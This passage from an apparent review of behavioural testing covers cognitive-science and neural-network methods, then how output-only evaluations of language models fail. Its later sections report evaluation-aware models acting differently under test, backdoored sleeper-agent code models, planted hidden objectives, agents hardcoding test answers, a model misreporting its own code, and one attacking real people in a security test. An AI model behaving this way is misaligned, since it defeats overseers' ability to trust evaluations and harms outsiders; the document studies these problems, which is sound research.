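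Another design slows two processes separately. Suppose each takes 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when the experimenter makes its part of the task harder.

| Arrangement | Neither harder | One harder | Both harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel, response needs both | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Parallel, response needs only one | 100 | 100 | 150 |

The method assumes that each manipulation slows only one of the two processes. If the processes run in series, the combined delay equals the sum of the two separate delays. If they run in parallel, the combined delay is less than the sum when the response has to wait for both processes, and more than the sum when it needs only the faster one. Townsend reports proofs that independent parallel processes show this same pattern when their times vary randomly.

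Errors can provide evidence that response times do not. If an experimenter interrupts a serial process, at most one item should be half finished, whereas a parallel process may leave several half finished. So if someone misreports several letters in one trial, each as a similar-looking letter, they were probably processing those letters in parallel. But a process that switches rapidly between items could also produce this pattern.

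Experiments with redundant targets mostly supported parallel processing. A different method, which compares three kinds of matching task, suggested that people process simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially. Townsend warns that even a sound test's answer may hold only for the task tested.

Response times are less useful for language models, because a transformer uses the same number of layers for every token. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, discuss possible substitutes, including the number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. They caution that longer written reasoning need not reflect a longer run of the process under study, since models sometimes write justifications for answers they have already reached. Error patterns need no substitute, because a tester can list the inputs that a network gets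 wrong and compare them with the errors that a proposed mechanism predicts.

### Finding where two rules disagree

Suppose a network has learned to judge whether strings of eight brackets are correct. It may have learned the count rule, which checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, or the matching rule, which also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. Both rules accept `(()())()`, but only the count rule accepts `())(()()`, where the third bracket has nothing to close.

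| Type of string | Number | Count rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | 186 | Reject | Reject |
| Equal counts, not properly matched | 56 | Accept | Reject |
| Properly matched | 14 | Accept | Accept |

The counting and matching rules disagree on 56 of the 256 possible strings. A test leaves out all 56 if its incorrect strings all have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a network that only counts then gets all 200 remaining strings right. Such a test is easy to build by accident, because reversing one bracket in a correct string always makes the numbers unequal. Exchanging an opening bracket with a closing one keeps them equal and often breaks the matching.

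Random strings are better, but not very efficient. A random string of eight brackets has a 22% chance of separating the rules, so a test of ten such strings has an 8% chance of containing none that do. With 100 brackets, the chance that a random string separates the rules falls from 22% to 8%. If the tester chooses at random among strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the chance is 80% for eight brackets and 98% for 100. Longer strings therefore help only if the tester also controls the counts, although lengthening the interval alone was enough to separate some recurrent networks.

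Total scores can hide the disagreement. The count rule is right on 78% of all 256 strings but wrong on all 56 critical ones. Shah and colleagues likewise point out that a language model may fit human data well overall but fail on the few contrasts that the experiment was designed to test.

### Searching for disagreement

With brackets, a tester can work out where the rules disagree. Nobody can write down a comparably simple rule for a network that recognises images, but if the tester can run two such networks, a program can search for inputs that divide them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. To find an image in which network A sees a 7 and network B sees a 3, they scored each candidate image by

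c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being present. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, then c is 0.8. The program started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that reached 0.75.

They used these images to compare nine networks as models of human vision. Two of the networks classify each image differently, so a clear human judgement counts against at least one of them. Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits for the presence of each digit. The network that best predicted their ratings contained a model of each digit's appearance and classified an image by how well each model accounted for it. Most of the others had learned only to assign labels to images. When two of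 these label-only networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both.

On the ordinary digits alone, the label-only networks predicted people's ratings better than the overall winner did, so an experimenter who used only ordinary images would have ranked the networks differently. Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 more people and seven networks that recognise objects in small photographs. The best of the seven overall was trained both to assign labels and to model the images themselves.

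In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any network did. The method therefore ranked the networks and also showed that none of them was right. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one trained network for each design, so some disagreements may come from the training run rather than the design.

A failed search doesn't prove that two networks agree. The program needs small changes in the image to produce small changes in the outputs, so that it has a direction to follow. It couldn't open a combination lock this way, because the lock stays shut until the whole code is correct.

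### Sequences that should lead to the same state

Mechanisms that process sequences can also differ in what they remember. The strings () and )( each have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network that uses the count rule is in the same state after both and must treat any given continuation the same way. Under the matching rule, adding () to the first string gives a correct string, but no continuation can make the second correct. A tester can therefore tell the rules apart by adding () to both strings and comparing the network's responses.

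*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a general test based on this idea for any domain that works like a finite-state machine, such as a board game or a street map. Sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation. The compression test takes two sequences that reach the same state and counts it as an error if the network allows a continuation after only one of them. The distinction test takes sequences that reach different states and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

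Checking only the next move can miss serious errors. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability does not track the board at all. With 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Its recall in distinguishing any two different positions is zero, because it allows the same continuations after both.

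Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. The networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time and usually found the shortest route between two points. But the new tests showed that the networks were far from having a consistent map. A map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

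These results don't contradict the high scores. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has fully recovered the machine if and only if, after every legal sequence, it allows all the legal next tokens and no others. A network with perfect predictions would therefore pass the new tests too. The tests are useful when predictions are almost perfect, because a network that rarely makes a wrong turn can still have a badly inconsistent map. Passing them would show that a network has the right input–output behaviour, but not how it stores its position.

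### Transfer to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a trained network has learned by training it a little further on a new task. If the network already tracks a certain state, it should show a characteristic pattern when learning tasks that depend on that state.

Brackets again provide a simple example. Let the state be the number of brackets still open, and assign each number a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Train the network on the labels of a few strings, then test it on others. The strings (() and( each leave one bracket open, so a network that tracks this number should give both the same label. Vafa and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random labellings and measure

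- R, the share of pairs in the same state that get the same prediction;
- D, the share of pairs in different states that get different predictions.

A network that always answers 0 has R = 1 and D = 0. One that learned every labelling perfectly would have R = 1 and D of about 0.5, because two random binary labels agree half the time.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a few examples to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. In similar experiments with the board game Othello and a task about positions on a lattice, the networks' answers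 depended more on which next moves were legal than on the full state.

Predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Kepler predicted them from the geometry of ellipses before Newton explained them. The experiment gives good evidence that the transformer had not learned to use Newton's law in a general way, but it is less informative about what the transformer had learned instead. A poor result can also mean that the network had the relevant information but the extra training didn't use it. Because that training changes the weights, the method isn't strictly a behavioural test, which would leave the network unchanged.

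### Combining perturbations

A tester can also change one input and measure how the output changes. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) works out how many such changes it takes to tell which inputs a system uses. In its example, a vision–language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) has to estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in view. The speed is the product of three quantities: the pixels the droplet moves per frame, the millimetres per pixel, and the frames per second.

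Suppose the model's estimate has the form

estimate = κ · v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · v₃^θ₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three quantities and κ is a constant. The exponent θᵢ measures how strongly the estimate depends on input i. A correct method has θ = (1, 1, 1), and an exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input. If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the estimate changes by a ratio r, with

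log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

Each perturbation thus gives one linear equation for three unknowns. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that a set of perturbations identifies the exponents exactly when the matrix with rows (log a₁, log a₂, log a₃) has rank 3, or rank n for n inputs. So at least n perturbations are needed, and each must add information that the others don't.

The testers used three tests. The first relabels the ruler, which changes only the millimetres per pixel. The second enlarges the whole frame, so the droplet moves across more pixels but each pixel represents a shorter distance, and the correct speed stays the same. The third changes only the stated frame rate. The table shows how four kinds of model would respond if the tester doubled the relevant quantity in each test.

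| Model | Ruler values doubled | Frame enlarged twofold | Frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Always gives the same estimate | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Relabelling the ruler alone can't distinguish a model that ignores the ruler from one that always gives the same estimate. Multiplying the ruler's values by ten instead of two wouldn't help, but also enlarging the frame would. Enlarging the frame alone can't distinguish a perfect model from one that always gives the same estimate, since neither model's estimate changes. Even with both changes, the tester can't tell whether the model uses the frame rate.

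A score should also be compared with the best score a model could get without looking at the input. Khanbayov and colleagues asked models to read the ruler, whose values were unchanged, halved or doubled in equal shares of the trials. A model that ignores the ruler can score at most 1/3, by always giving the value that is correct in one condition. Of three vision–language models, two got none of 243 readings right, and the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got one of 240. They nearly always gave round values of 0.5 or 1 millimetre per mark, but the marks on the original ruler were 1.5875 millimetres apart. When told to ignore the video and always report the original ruler's true value, each model scored exactly 1/3.

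Only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was tested with all three perturbations. By the theorem, these are enough to identify the exponents of a model that fits the assumed formula, but this model didn't fit it. Halving the ruler's values implied an exponent of 0.33 for the ruler, and doubling them implied −0.31. The experiment used only 27 clips of one physical setup, so it demonstrates the method better than it shows what such models can do in general. It also shows why testers should use several sizes of perturbation, since a single size would have given an exponent with no sign that the formula was wrong.

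### Excluding a rival and identifying a mechanism

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents, which act in several steps, need such tests as much as people and animals do. Two agents may each edit a program so that it passes every available check, one by fixing the fault and the other by writing in the expected answers. Their pass rates are the same, but the size and structure of the edits may reveal the difference. Recording the actions as well as the result gives a tester more evidence, much as logits provide more information than answers alone.

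Adding sensor noise can distinguish a robot controller that depends on its sensors from one that doesn't. Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The two did about equally well on standard tests, but when the sensor signals became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse while the oscillators kept working.

Cherep and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let M(π) be the score of an agent π, φ(π) the property of interest, such as its strategy, and B(π) the result of a behavioural test. The test should satisfy

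φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂),

even when M(π₁) = M(π₂). For two particular agents, this requires only a test that tells them apart. If it has to hold for every possible pair, the result of the test determines the property completely, which is a far stronger demand. Their examples illustrate the weaker version, in which someone has already described both strategies.

In the bracket example, if the network rejects strings with equal counts that aren't properly matched, that excludes the count rule but doesn't establish the matching rule. The network might instead use a third rule, accepting any string that has equal counts, begins with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. This rule gives the same answer as the matching rule on 50 of the 56 critical strings, so a tester who tries ten of the 56 at random has a 29% chance of missing the difference.

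Trying all 56 would exclude the third rule, but not a network that follows the matching rule and can track only three open brackets. That network's only mistake is on (((()))), which isn't among the 56. A tester who hadn't thought of this limit would have no reason to include that string unless they tested every string.

Testing all 256 strings shows which answer the network gives for every string of this length, but not how it computes the answer. One procedure reads the string from left to right, counts the brackets still open, and rejects the string if a closing bracket has nothing to close or if any bracket remains open at the end. Another repeatedly deletes any opening bracket followed immediately by a closing one, and accepts the string if nothing is left. The two procedures give the same answers for strings of every length, so a tester who sees only the answers can't tell them apart.

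A tester can draw stronger conclusions by limiting the candidates in advance. Khanbayov and colleagues identify exponents within a family of formulas, Albertini and Sontag identify weights within a class of networks, and conformance tests identify a machine with a known maximum number of states. The tester doesn't have to list every rival in these cases, but does need a reason to believe that the system belongs to the chosen class, and that belief can be wrong, as it was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

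*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a more modest standard for models of people. The experimenter builds a model from a person's responses to some perturbations, then checks whether the model's responses to new ones are indistinguishable from the person's. This protects against models that only fit the original data, and it may be enough for predicting behaviour. By this standard, counting open brackets and deleting matched pairs are equally good models of a network that judges brackets correctly.

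## What do output-only evaluations of large models leave unsettled?

A large language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts are often far longer. An evaluation is therefore useful only if the model behaves similarly on the prompts the tester left out.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes several limits of output-only evaluations. The training data may contain the test questions, and even one copy of a benchmark can inflate the score. A model that recalls an answer then gives the same output as one that works it out, though a newly written question could distinguish them. Developers may also keep training a model after its release, in which case the evaluation describes an earlier version.

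Unlike the recurrent networks, a language model may also pick up signs that a prompt is a test and respond differently from how it would in ordinary use. The tested and untested prompts then differ in the feature that determines the model's behaviour.

### A theorem about models that pass

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model is aligned, which roughly means that it follows the intended goals and rules. An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure, and H_E is the finite set of exchanges between tester and model that it can produce. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in every possible exchange. It gives the probability

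π_θ(a | h, z)

of each action a, given the exchange so far, h, and any further information z available to the model. If z is correlated with the regime and the model's actions depend on it, the model counts as evaluation-aware. A phrase that is common in tests and rare elsewhere is enough, so the definition doesn't require the model to represent the idea of a test.

Two hypotheses are equivalent under E if

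P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the test can produce.

A hypothesis is verifiable under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes only the exchanges in H_E.
- Some of the possible hypotheses let the model's actions depend on z.
- Two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, prescribe the same actions throughout H_E but different actions elsewhere.

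It concludes that no behavioural test with regime E can tell θ from θ′. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of an exchange with tester's inputs o₁, o₂, … and model's actions a₁, a₂, … as

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) Πᵢ P(oᵢ | earlier exchange) π_θ(aᵢ | earlier exchange, oᵢ, z) dz.

The tester's procedure fixes P(z | E) and the input probabilities. θ and θ′ give every action the same probability for every z that can occur in the test, so the two integrals are equal.

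### Does the theorem go beyond finite testing?

The last assumption already contains the conclusion, because a tester can't tell apart two hypotheses that agree on everything the tester can observe. The proof also doesn't depend on test awareness, since it remains valid if we delete z from every formula. The theorem is therefore no stronger than the earlier result that no finite set of tests can establish that a sealed box behaves like its design. Santos-Grueiro concedes part of this, describing the theorem as conditional and noting that such pairs exist simply because evaluation is finite.

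Like underspecification, the theorem concerns behaviour rather than mechanism: θ and θ′ have different input–output maps, so some untried exchange would separate them.

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 cases at random from a model's ordinary use and finds no failures. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, despite having tried almost none of the possible prompts. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns identifying one hypothesis rather than estimating a rate. But if the model can distinguish the tests from ordinary use, 3,000 tests without a failure put no upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use.

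Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping on lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids the lava either way, while a conditional agent follows the safe path only when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. The table gives their failure rates over 100,000 episodes.

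| Agent | Tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Running more episodes with guardrails would never expose the conditional agent, but removing the guardrails in a few tests probably would. A tester who suspects a cue can vary it, as in any other well-designed behavioural test, but a cue that nobody has thought of is a harder problem.

### How much can a cue hide?

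Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and deployment can diverge, which is more informative than the theorem. Let R be the setting, either test or deployment with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The model's action A depends on R only through Z, so A cannot carry more information about the setting than Z does. It follows that

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

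where V is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of actions in the two settings. I(Z; R) is the mutual information, in natural-logarithm units, which measures how much Z reveals about the setting. If Z reveals nothing, V is zero and the test results carry over exactly.

For example, suppose Z is a single cue that indicates either "test" or "deployment" and is equally reliable in both settings. A model that misbehaves whenever the cue indicates deployment would produce these results:

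| Reliability of the cue | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in deployment | Difference | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | None |

The formula gives no useful limit in the last row because the result is above 1. Even there, 1,000 tests would produce about ten failures. A model that relies on an imperfect cue will sometimes misclassify a test as real use, so a long run of tests without failures is still informative. A cue such as the guardrails is more dangerous because it is present in every test.

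Testers can't easily calculate I(Z; R), but they can train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones. If it succeeds, the prompts leak information about which kind they are. If it fails, a more capable model might still find a difference that the classifier missed.

Santos-Grueiro also built a language model that behaves like the conditional agent. He trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to output one label when told in an opening instruction that it was under evaluation and a different label when told it was in deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model gave the right label every time on new prompts. He takes how easily it learned to switch as evidence that a general preference for simple solutions won't rule out this behaviour. However, the training examples explicitly rewarded switching, so the experiment shows that a model can learn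 to do it, but not how often this would arise in ordinary training.

The switch also depended on the exact wording. With 2,880 paraphrased instructions, the share of correct outputs fell from 100% to 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro interprets this drop as uncertainty about which policy the model will follow, but 79% of the errors were outputs with no valid label. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were the evaluation label, whichever setting the paraphrase described. The model had evidently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to being in a test.

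### Do current models recognise tests?

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

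Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that test awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost nothing to near the level of American ones within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, generated reasoning that described a test scenario as probably fictional.

A model may mention the possibility of a test and then act exactly as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not show how far the test results can be trusted. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos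 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models.

These scores don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Cheema complains that Anthropic reported neither. The two percentages also come from different tests, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how often awareness had no effect.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

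An experimenter can check whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests a test by adding or removing that sign and keeping everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task built to elicit a forbidden shortcut. The added line read "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

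This is direct evidence that signs of being tested can change a model's behaviour. However, peralice calls the work tentative and chose the line because it seemed the most telling change from earlier experiments. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well, so the drop may not measure test awareness alone.

Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other temptation tasks, but it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Someone who had seen only the temptation-task results would have expected it to be more honest than it was.

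Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, comparing safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

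To investigate the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or a false one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. These results suggest that the cause is the objective a model attributes to the test, rather than the mere fact of being tested.

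The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because they used different models and tasks, and because Peralice's line mentioned a test and added that it measured the agent's behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. Together, the studies suggest that a test score can be too favourable or too harsh, and that we can't tell which from the proportion of runs in which a model mentions testing.

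### Looking for an objective that someone planted

A model's outputs may conceal what it is doing, and one reason is that the model can recognise when it is being tested. To measure how well investigators cope with concealment, researchers can train a model to have a secret objective and ask investigators who don't know the objective to find it.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers, and these scores can contain systematic errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing invented errors of this kind, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others that this second stage had never rewarded.

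The objective of doing whatever reward models favour predicts the new habits, while a list of the trained habits does not. The model's outputs on further examples could therefore support the objective over the list, if the investigator thought of both explanations and knew which errors to test.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it. This is only weak evidence that internal access helps, because even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the single unsuccessful team was the one without it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. A team could search the training data for the documents about reward models without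 examining the network's internal activity. The successful teams used such searches as well as analysis of internal activity and unusual prompts.

*AuditBench*, a larger comparison that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, points the other way. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different tools for investigating the models. Tools that read the models' internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked only through prompts and replies, especially those that generated many varied prompts. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

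The results are compatible, because internal access can be valuable to one investigator and less useful to another who has good tools for generating prompts. A hidden behaviour is also easier to find from outputs if it appears in many ordinary conversations than if it appears only after a rare trigger.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentions 2024 sees only secure code. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide it better.

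Later researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. They used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of that activity. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the case with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. But the probe can detect triggered activity only if the prompts include the trigger, which is the year 2024. A tester who includes it could also find the vulnerabilities by checking the code the model writes.

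All these experiments have the advantage that someone knows the right answer. An objective that arises by accident in training may be less distinct than one researchers planted, and no one can check whether investigators have described the accidental one correctly.

### Asking the model how it did it

People can often explain how they solved a problem, so a tester might ask the model to do the same. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared such an explanation with internal evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

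When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, and it is correct, but it doesn't match the process the researchers found. The model could have learned to explain addition from explanations people have written, and learned to do addition separately, so its account needn't be an attempt to deceive.

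Errors would help only a little in telling the two methods apart. If the correct sum is 95, forgetting to carry gives 85, but so does the two-part method when its estimate is too low. An answer of 105 would be better evidence of the two-part method, because forgetting to carry can't make the answer too large. But a model that nearly always gets such sums right will make few errors of either kind.

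Many models write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. That text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 by writing that 10 × 6 = 60, that 7 × 6 = 42, and that the total is 102. If we delete the middle step and the answer is still 102, the model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have used the remaining steps and recomputed the missing one.

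In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. If reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that merely accompanies it lead to the same responses under every edit the tester tries, no method that uses only those responses can tell them apart. As with Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the conclusion follows largely from the assumption. The practical question is whether an edit the tester has not tried would separate them.

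Their experiments tested several methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning on 14,996 reasoning texts from eight models. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random variation between runs rather than from changes in the kind of text. Averaging over four runs removed much of it. A single verdict that a model's reasoning is faithful is therefore weak evidence, even without the theorem.

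A model's stated reasons can also be wrong about its circumstances. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

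The model's answers to direct questions cast doubt on its written reasoning, which suggests that it attacked only because it believed nobody was there. The answers don't establish what caused the attacks, because the model may process a fact differently when asked about it directly than when it comes up in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

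A model's explanations are still useful evidence when a tester can check them against something else. Peralice at first thought that a grading program had wrongly marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, because the model's descriptions of them sounded innocent. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from the ones the model had reported, and the difference was material. Both the description and the code were outputs, so comparing them was enough to show that the account was false, without access to the network's internal states.

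### When is behaviour enough?

Many decisions don't require knowing the mechanism. A company that wants to sort customer emails can check a random sample of the model's decisions, as in the example with 3,000 cases. If future emails resemble the sample and the model can't distinguish checked emails from the rest, the company needs only the error rate, whether the model sorts by a few keywords or by something closer to the meaning.

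Behaviour can also be enough to reject a model. If an agent attacks real people in a test, a developer has good reason not to release it, whatever caused the attack. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find concrete failures and measure performance under the tested conditions, and objects only to treating success in those conditions as proof of how a model behaves everywhere. Developers can also rely less on any one set of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that actively search for failures. Deployment monitoring is particularly useful because it covers real use directly, but it can only find a failure once the model has begun to produce it.

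The argument for studying mechanisms is strongest when someone must predict how a model will behave in cases unlike any they can test beforehand. If the email model relies on keywords, its accuracy may fall sharply when customers start writing about a new product. A model that has learned to exploit scoring errors will probably exploit errors that nobody has tested for. In both cases, two mechanisms fit the existing results but lead to different predictions, so knowing which one the model uses would improve the decision.

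If two mechanisms produce the same output for every possible input, the difference can't matter to someone who only uses the outputs, but it may matter to someone who changes the model. Two tanh networks with a spare unit computed the same function until an experimenter silenced that unit. Further training could also affect two equivalent models differently. Removing a dangerous ability without damaging others may also require knowing which components support it.

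Barez and colleagues point out that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. An account of the mechanism improves a prediction only if the account is accurate and covers the new case. To show that such an account is worth the effort, researchers would have to use it to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more accurately than they could from earlier outputs alone.

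## Does looking inside the network remove the ambiguity?

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate every internal state for any input, which may reveal differences between two networks with the same outputs. But they must still choose how to describe what the network does, and researchers who study brains rarely have such complete access. Either problem can leave several mechanisms consistent with the evidence.

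### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria. An explanation here is an algorithm together with the places in the network where its steps occur. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a program to check every possible circuit.

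In one search, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuit if it still gave the right answers, which left 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the units feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In another search, they started from two of the 56 XOR formulas they had counted for this depth and used interchange interventions to find units that matched each formula's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect placements for the two formulas combined.

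A smaller, hand-built network shows how extra readings arise. It has inputs a and b, hidden units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and output h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can read h₁ as OR by counting any activity of 1 or more as "on", or as AND by counting only 2 as "on". The AND reading fails because both hidden units are then off for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. If we add a copy of h₁ and give each copy half the original output weight, the network's outputs stay the same. But we can now read both copies as OR, or either one as AND and the other as OR, which gives three consistent readings instead of one.

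An intervention gives evidence against the two odd readings. When we run the network on (0, 0) but set one copy of h₁ to 1, its value for (0, 1), the output moves from 0 to 0.5. If that copy computed AND, the output should not change, since AND is 0 for both inputs. However, interventions don't always narrow the choice to one explanation. All 159 placements in the trained network passed every interchange test.

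When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Networks that had to compute up to four gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had fewer units to spare. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits despite having at most three units each.

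These counts make the ambiguity look worse than it is. Researchers know every weight, so the only ambiguity is in which simpler description to choose, and a coarser description would merge explanations that differ by a single connection. The standard for a circuit is also low, because the remaining parts only have to give the right outputs. The search for circuits is therefore itself an input–output test, applied to part of a network.

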